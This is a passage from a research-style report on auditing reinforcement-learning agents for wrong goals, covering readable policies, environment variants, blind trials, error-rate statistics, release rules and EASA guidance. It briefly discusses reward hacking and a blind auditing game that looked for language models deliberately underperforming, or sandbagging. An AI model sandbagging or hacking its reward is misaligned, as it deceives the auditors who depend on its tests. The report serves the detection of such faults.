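A difference of 1 between the scores means the agent should choose A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

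These scores come from watching the agent choose. Brown and Young also took the more ambitious step of predicting the scores from the training sequence alone, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's values as ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. A table of strengths, the same for all agents, determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

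To illustrate the forecast with invented numbers, suppose shape has a strength of 2 and colour has a strength of 1, with no spillover, and an agent trains on a red cross. After training, the model assigns another object a share of the red cross's value, equal to the squared strengths of the features they have in common divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A red ring shares only the colour, so it gets 20%. The model therefore predicts that the agent will go for the blue cross. In the real experiments, shape tended to matter more than colour.

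The same arithmetic explains why early goals can persist. If there is no spillover, a second stage of training changes only how much the agent values the second target's features. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a black ring should still put some value on red things and on crosses.

With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, this model predicted preferences better than the simpler alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still made good predictions for agents with two. An alternative that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture much about the effect of order.

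Forecasts appeal to auditors because they could warn a developer about a training plan before anyone carries it out. But a forecast is evidence about the training recipe, not the particular agent. Brown and Young trained only one agent per recipe. A forecast based on training history would be the same for all 100 of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so it would be wrong about some of them.

The method also needs a list of the features that might matter. The researchers had this list because they had built the objects out of colours and shapes, but nobody knows what the equivalent list would be for a robot. A developer would also have to train a large collection of comparable agents first, which is feasible for small mazes but not for a system that is expensive to train.

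### Using learned rules to choose tests

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) combines a partly readable policy with tests of the original agent. Its method, LEGIBLE, starts by recording 600 episodes of play and extracting simple rules from them, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The rules don't have to cover everything the agent does, but each must be at least 90% accurate.

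A person then describes the symmetries of the game. In Pac-Man, a rule about north should also hold for east, south and west if every direction in the rule turns by the same amount. LEGIBLE uses these symmetries to turn each rule into a set of related rules, then reruns the agent and makes it obey them. If the reward goes up significantly, the agent had evidently learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in others like it.

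In six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 2% of the tests that forced or blocked actions at random. In five driving simulations, the range was 5% to 16%. Randomly generated rules did better than LEGIBLE in three of these five, so the symmetries the researchers supplied for driving may not have been the most useful. The lowest figures may partly reflect chance, because the researchers counted a weakness whenever the improvement had a p-value below 0.05, and up to about one in 20 rule sets that made no difference would be expected to pass that threshold.

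Training for twice as long didn't remove the agents' weaknesses in Pac-Man. They scored 1,591 on average in the full-sized level, and 1,552 after the extra training. When the researchers combined the most helpful rules and enforced them, the score rose to 2,014.

LEGIBLE looks for inconsistency rather than wrong goals, so it would find little in an agent that pursues a proxy goal consistently in every direction. It might still work on the CoinRun agent if someone combined it with a variant of the game. Since the coin is always to the right in training, the extracted rules could include "go right if the coin is to the right". The mirrored rule, "go left if the coin is to the left", would never apply in the ordinary game. It would apply in a variant with coins on both sides, where making the agent obey it should raise the reward and expose the fault. But testing the agent in that variant would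 have exposed the fault even without LEGIBLE.

### What a readable policy adds

Even with these methods or a readable policy, auditors still need to test the original agent in a changed environment. A readable policy can help them choose which environments to build. An auditor with no suspicions might have to try dozens, but one who has noticed that INTERPRETER's Pong program checks the opponent's paddle can start with a single variant.

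A readable policy also makes the suspicion more precise. A saliency map can draw attention to the opponent's paddle, and a search can find games the agent loses, but neither gives the rule that connects the paddle to the losses. The readable program contains that rule, so the auditor can predict where the agent's paddle will go when the opponent stands still, and check the prediction on the original agent.

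The results of one method can also guide another. When the levels with the highest regret have nothing obvious in common, the auditor could trace the path that the readable policy takes in each and see whether the same test recurs. Without a usable list of objects, the auditor can't get a readable policy and has to rely on variants, maps or the search. The table compares what each method needs and what it is most likely to miss.

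| Method | Access needed | Human effort | Kind of agent | Must the intended goal be known? | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable policy | Simulator, and the agent's choice in any situation | Reading the policy, from half an hour for a short program to weeks for large trees | Agents whose surroundings reduce to a list of features | Yes, to judge the cues | The surrogate uses a harmless cue where the agent uses a wrong one |
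| Environment variants | The agent and a simulator that someone can edit | Building each variant and a control | Any agent that runs in a simulator | Yes, to judge the behaviour | A cue that nobody thought of changing |
| Saliency maps | The network's output on altered frames | Watching videos | Agents that see images | Yes, to judge what is highlighted | A legitimate object that the agent uses in the wrong way |
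| Mechanistic interpretability | The whole network | A research project for one small network | Neural networks, so far small ones | Yes, to know what to look for | A second goal alongside the intended one |
| Regret search | The agent, a level generator, the reward and the best possible score | Writing the generator and sorting the worst levels | Agents trained on generated levels | Yes, as a reward | Situations that the generator can't produce |
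| Forecast from training history | Training records and many comparable agents | Training and testing hundreds of agents | Small maze agents so far | Not for the forecast, only to judge it | Differences between agents with the same training |
| Rule-guided testing | The agent's Q values, a simulator and a list of features | Describing the game's symmetries | Q-learning agents with a short list of actions | Yes, as a reward | A wrong goal that the agent pursues consistently |

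## Measuring the audit's error rate and setting a release rule

None of the studies of readable policies measured a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, so someone would have to run a trial to measure them before a developer could rely on the audit to decide on a release. The developer also needs a written procedure so that different audit teams follow the same steps. Before the audit starts, the developer needs to set a rule for what happens after each result.

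### A blind trial

The organisers would first train planted-goal agents, whose goals they know. In CoinRun, they could keep the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, which is how the fault arose in the original experiment. They could also reward the agent for reaching the end of the level whether or not it touches the coin. That gives them more control over the goal, but the agent may ignore the coin more completely than a naturally faulty one, which would make the audit look better than it is. They would train sound agents in the same game with the coin in random places. The sound and faulty agents need the same kind of network and about the same skill, or auditors could pick out the faulty ones by how well they jump.

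The organisers would determine the correct label for each agent by running it in environment variants that the auditors never see. They can't infer the label from the training recipe, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training can end up preferring different things. Brown and Young have already recorded the preferences of each of their maze agents, so those agents are a possible test bed.

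Someone who doesn't know the labels would then extract a surrogate from every agent using the same method and feature list, because a person who knew the labels might add a revealing feature only for the faulty agents. The organisers would assign auditors at random to four groups.

| Group | What the auditors receive |
|---|---|
| Recordings | Videos of the agent on levels like those with the coin at the end |
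| Variants | The agent and a simulator they can edit |
| Readable policy | The surrogate and its fidelity scores |
| Readable policy and variants | The surrogate, the agent and a simulator they can edit |

Every group would get the intended goal in writing and the same number of hours. The most useful comparison is between auditors who can only build variants and auditors who also have the readable policy, since it shows whether reading a policy helps people choose variants. The recordings group sees only levels with the coin at the end, so if its auditors do much better than guessing, the agents probably differ in some way that gives the labels away.

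For each agent, auditors would decide whether it is faulty, name the goal they think it pursues, and predict what it will do in a variant they haven't run. An auditor who flags the CoinRun agent as faulty because it seems to avoid enemies has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A scorer who doesn't know which group an auditor belongs to would count the misses and false alarms, and the organisers would record the hours spent. The auditors' confidence shouldn't affect the score, because Towers and colleagues' participants were often confident and wrong.

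A trial in which half the agents are faulty measures both error rates efficiently. But auditors who find a fault in every other policy may read more carefully than auditors who have just read 50 sound ones, so some batches should contain very few faulty agents. The auditors should not know what share of any batch is faulty.

Researchers have already run blind audits of language models with planted objectives, but on too small a scale to measure error rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team audited ten models to find those that deliberately underperformed in tests. The researchers say the game showed how methods fail but provides no quantitative guarantees. They also explored several methods only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming, and warn that success under those conditions isn't strong evidence that a method would have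 worked blind. Likewise, if someone reading the Pong program today notices the test on the opponent's paddle, that isn't strong evidence that a blind auditor would have noticed it.

### How many agents the trial needs

Suppose the audit misses each faulty agent with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

An audit with a miss rate of 4.9% has a 5% chance of catching all 60 faulty agents. An audit that catches all 60 could therefore still have a miss rate of about 5%, or one faulty agent in 20. The table gives the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, for several possible results.

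| Faulty agents in the trial | Missed | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 60 | 12 | about 30% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Similar limits apply to false alarms. If auditors flag none of 60 sound agents, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, and if they flag six, it could be about 19%.

These limits assume each agent is an independent test, which is optimistic if the agents have much in common. Suppose the 60 faulty agents come from six games, and auditors either always or never notice the fault in a given game. The trial then contains only six independent results, and the upper limit after no misses rises from 4.9% to 39%. Testing a few agents in each of many games is therefore better than testing many agents in a few games. Even a large trial in games wouldn't give the miss rate for a warehouse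 robot, whose cues may be much harder to list.

Comparing two groups takes more agents. If the readable policy raised the share of faults caught from 65% to 80%, each group would need to examine about 140 faulty agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. The groups can examine the same agents as long as no auditor sees an agent twice. If each group also examined 140 sound agents, and each 31-test program took half an hour to read, one group would spend 140 hours reading, or less than four working weeks for one person. Building variants would take more time, but the trial looks feasible for small games.

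### What the error rates mean for releases

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 agents, of which 100 are faulty. The audit catches 80% of the faulty agents and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 170 agents, of which 80 are faulty, and passes 830, of which 20 are faulty. If the developer releases only the agents that pass, 2.4% of the released agents are faulty, compared with 10% if it releases them all.

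More than half of the flagged agents are sound, so a flagged agent should get another test before anyone retrains it. The next table keeps the assumed rates of 80% and 10% and varies the share of audited agents that are faulty.

| Faulty before the audit (assumed) | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Share of flagged agents that are faulty | Passed, out of 1,000 | Share of passed agents that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
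| 1% | 107 | 7.5% | 893 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 830 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 310 | 77% | 690 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 450 | 89% | 550 | 18% |

A faulty agent passes 20% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of a fault by 4.5, whatever share of agents is faulty to begin with. That is a worthwhile improvement when faults are rare, but if half the agents are faulty, nearly one in five of those that pass still has the fault. More than half could be faulty under a recipe like the original CoinRun training, in which the coin never moved. A developer using such a recipe would gain more from varying the training levels than from auditing the trained agents.

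These figures are also uncertain because the trial only estimates the miss rate. If auditors had missed 12 of 60 faulty agents, the best estimate would be the 20% assumed here, but the true rate could be about 30%. At that rate, the audit would pass 30 of the 100 faulty agents in the example, and 3.6% of the released agents would be faulty.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose the developer puts the 830 passed agents through a second check that also catches 80% of faulty agents and flags 10% of sound ones. If its errors are unrelated to the reading's errors, it catches 16 of the remaining 20 faulty agents and flags 81 of the 810 sound ones. The developer then releases 733 agents, four of them (0.5%) faulty.

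The two checks might instead depend on the same guess about which cues agents use. An auditor who never thinks of the red colour channel will leave it out of the surrogate's feature list and won't build a variant that changes it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed agents depend on cues that nobody thought of. The second check can't catch those 15, and it catches four of the other five. That leaves 16 faulty agents among 745, or 2.1%, compared with 2.4% after the reading alone. The developer still holds back another 81 sound agents.

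The figure of 15 is invented, but the trial could measure the real overlap by recording which agents each group missed. If readers and variant builders each miss 20% of faulty agents and their errors are independent, both groups should miss the same agent in only 4% of cases. A rate close to 20% would mean that each group caught few of the faulty agents the other missed.

A developer can reduce the overlap by using a different source of ideas for the second check. One source is a regret search, which doesn't start from a list of cues. A separate team could also write its own list of features before seeing the one used for the surrogate. If two people read the same tree, one might catch what the other overlooks, but neither can find a feature that the tree doesn't contain.

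### A release procedure

A sensible procedure uses the readable policy to suggest tests and bases the release decision on how the original agent behaves in them. Before extraction, the audit team writes down the intended goal, the cues that goal requires, and the conditions the agent is likely to meet after release. The team also sets the pass marks and the number of runs for each test in advance, so that it isn't tempted to lower a pass mark for an agent that narrowly fails.

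The team first measures the surrogate's fidelity, or how often it matches the agent, on separating states, where two cues imply different actions. The team might require a match in 95% of 200 such states for every pair of cues on its list, though it would have to run a trial to set both numbers. If the surrogate falls short, the team adds features or allows a larger tree, then tests the revised surrogate on unused states. If the match is still poor, the team stops using the surrogate and continues with variants and a search for bad levels.

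Two readers then separately list each cue in the policy with the action that follows. For every suspicious cue, and for every required cue that is missing, they write down the failure they expect and a variant that should produce it. The prediction should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong, and a drop in score is too vague. In Pong, the readers could predict that when the opponent stops moving, the agent's paddle will stay within five pixels of the opponent's height in at least 80% of the frames before the ball comes back.

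The team then runs the original agent and a control agent trained in the variant, both in that variant. If the control fails too, the team has to build another variant. Farooq and Iqbal's drone study followed a similar order, ending with runs of the original networks. The table shows what should follow from each result.

| Decision point | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on separating states | Too low after a second attempt | Continue without the readable policy |
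| Reading | Suspicious cue, or required cue missing | Predict a failure and build the variant |
| Reading | Nothing suspicious | Go on to the standard variants and the search |
| Confirming variant | The agent fails as predicted | Block the release, then repair or retrain |
| Confirming variant | The agent fails in another way | Block the release if the failure could matter in use, and look for a new explanation |
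| Confirming variant | The agent succeeds | Drop this suspicion, then go on to the standard variants and the search |
| Standard variants and search | The agent fails in conditions it may meet after release | Block the release, then repair or retrain |
| Standard variants and search | No important failure | Release for the conditions tested, with monitoring |

A failure by the original agent is enough to block a release, even if nobody can explain it. A suspicious test in the surrogate justifies only a delay, since it may be an artifact of fitting. If nobody can build a variant that settles the question, the developer can restrict the agent to conditions in which the suspect cue and the right one agree, or withhold it. If the developer plans to release the readable policy itself, a bad rule in it is a fault in the product and can block the release once the team shows that the agent could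 reach a situation where the rule applies.

A clean reading should not be enough to release an agent. The surrogate may not rely on the same wrong cue as the agent, and even at the favourable rates assumed above, the audit misses a fifth of the faulty agents. The standard variants are meant to catch some of these agents, so people who haven't seen the readable policy should choose the variants.

The fix depends on the cause. If the reward left out something the designers wanted, as in Seaquest, they have to change the reward. If the reward was right but the training levels never separated the intended goal from the one the agent learned, they have to add levels that do. Either way, retraining produces a different agent, which needs a new audit. That audit needs at least some variants the developer hasn't seen, because a developer who trained on the old variants might have fixed the agent's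 behaviour only on those.

The rule should also limit how many times a developer can retrain and re-audit an agent. Suppose a training recipe always produces the fault, and the audit misses it 20% of the time, independently for each new agent. A developer who keeps retraining with that recipe has a 67% chance of getting a faulty agent through the audit within five attempts. After a second confirmed failure, for example, the developer should have to change the recipe and explain why they expect the change to remove the fault.

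### What regulators and assurance guidance ask for

No regulator appears to require a readable policy for a learned controller yet. The closest guidance calls for independent testing, some kind of explanation, and monitoring after release.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method for building a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, is academic guidance with no legal force. It covers the process from setting safety requirements to observing the trained agent in the complete system. An independent team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they build the agent. That team is supposed to look beyond the reward and test potentially unsafe situations, particularly ones that could expose reward hacking, in which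 an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't want. If the agent fails, the developers return to an earlier stage.

Under the guidance, a team that uses a simplified model to prove something about the agent should check that the model still captures the system's important features. This is similar to requiring evidence of fidelity, but the guidance does not require a readable policy.

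Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. It met all three requirements, on average, in the developers' 1,000 trials and in the verification team's 500 random trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues treat this as a failure and advise revising the training and test plans. According to the simplified model, the vehicle met the requirements, so a developer who relied on that model alone would have missed the problem.

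The example also shows why a release rule needs to specify the number of runs. With 250 trials, the success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the vehicle's true rate near the obstacle could be above 60%. Even the 60.8% in the random trials is too close to the 60% minimum to show that the vehicle meets it. Someone should also check the written requirements, because the printed formulas swap the two outcomes and, taken literally, require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions.

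The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing guidance on machine learning in aviation. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, leaves reinforcement learning to a later version. Under objective EXP-03, applicants should identify and document the methods they use to meet the stated needs for explanation. The examples include saliency maps and local approximation, which usually means fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour around one decision. EASA describes these examples as illustrative because they apply mainly to networks that process images. A distilled tree could presumably count as an explanation method too, but EXP-03 doesn't require one.

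Other objectives in the same paper call for a measure of confidence in each output, and for recordings that allow investigators to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. For the CoinRun agent, a monitor that tracks the coin's position could raise an alarm when the coin appears away from the end of the level. This could show when the agent has left the conditions in which the two goals agree, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's goal. EASA also said it would initially exclude machine learning from the most safety-critical functions.

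In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal.

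In June, EASA (2026) extended its guidance to reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, and took comments until 12 August. The announcement doesn't list the evidence that applicants would need for a learned controller, so a developer would have to check the draft. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an agent that issues heading and altitude changes, lists its explanation method as "under investigation". The candidates include breaking the reward into its components and changing the inputs to see how the policy responds.

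In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for explanations "fit for the safety and operational context" and suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also proposes that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under this proposal, if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation would have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

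The same principle could apply to a language model that reads policies for an auditor. If the model reports a suspicious cue, the auditor can test the original agent in a variant of the environment. A report that the policy looks clean gives the auditor no specific claim to test, so anyone relying on that report needs to know the model's miss rate.
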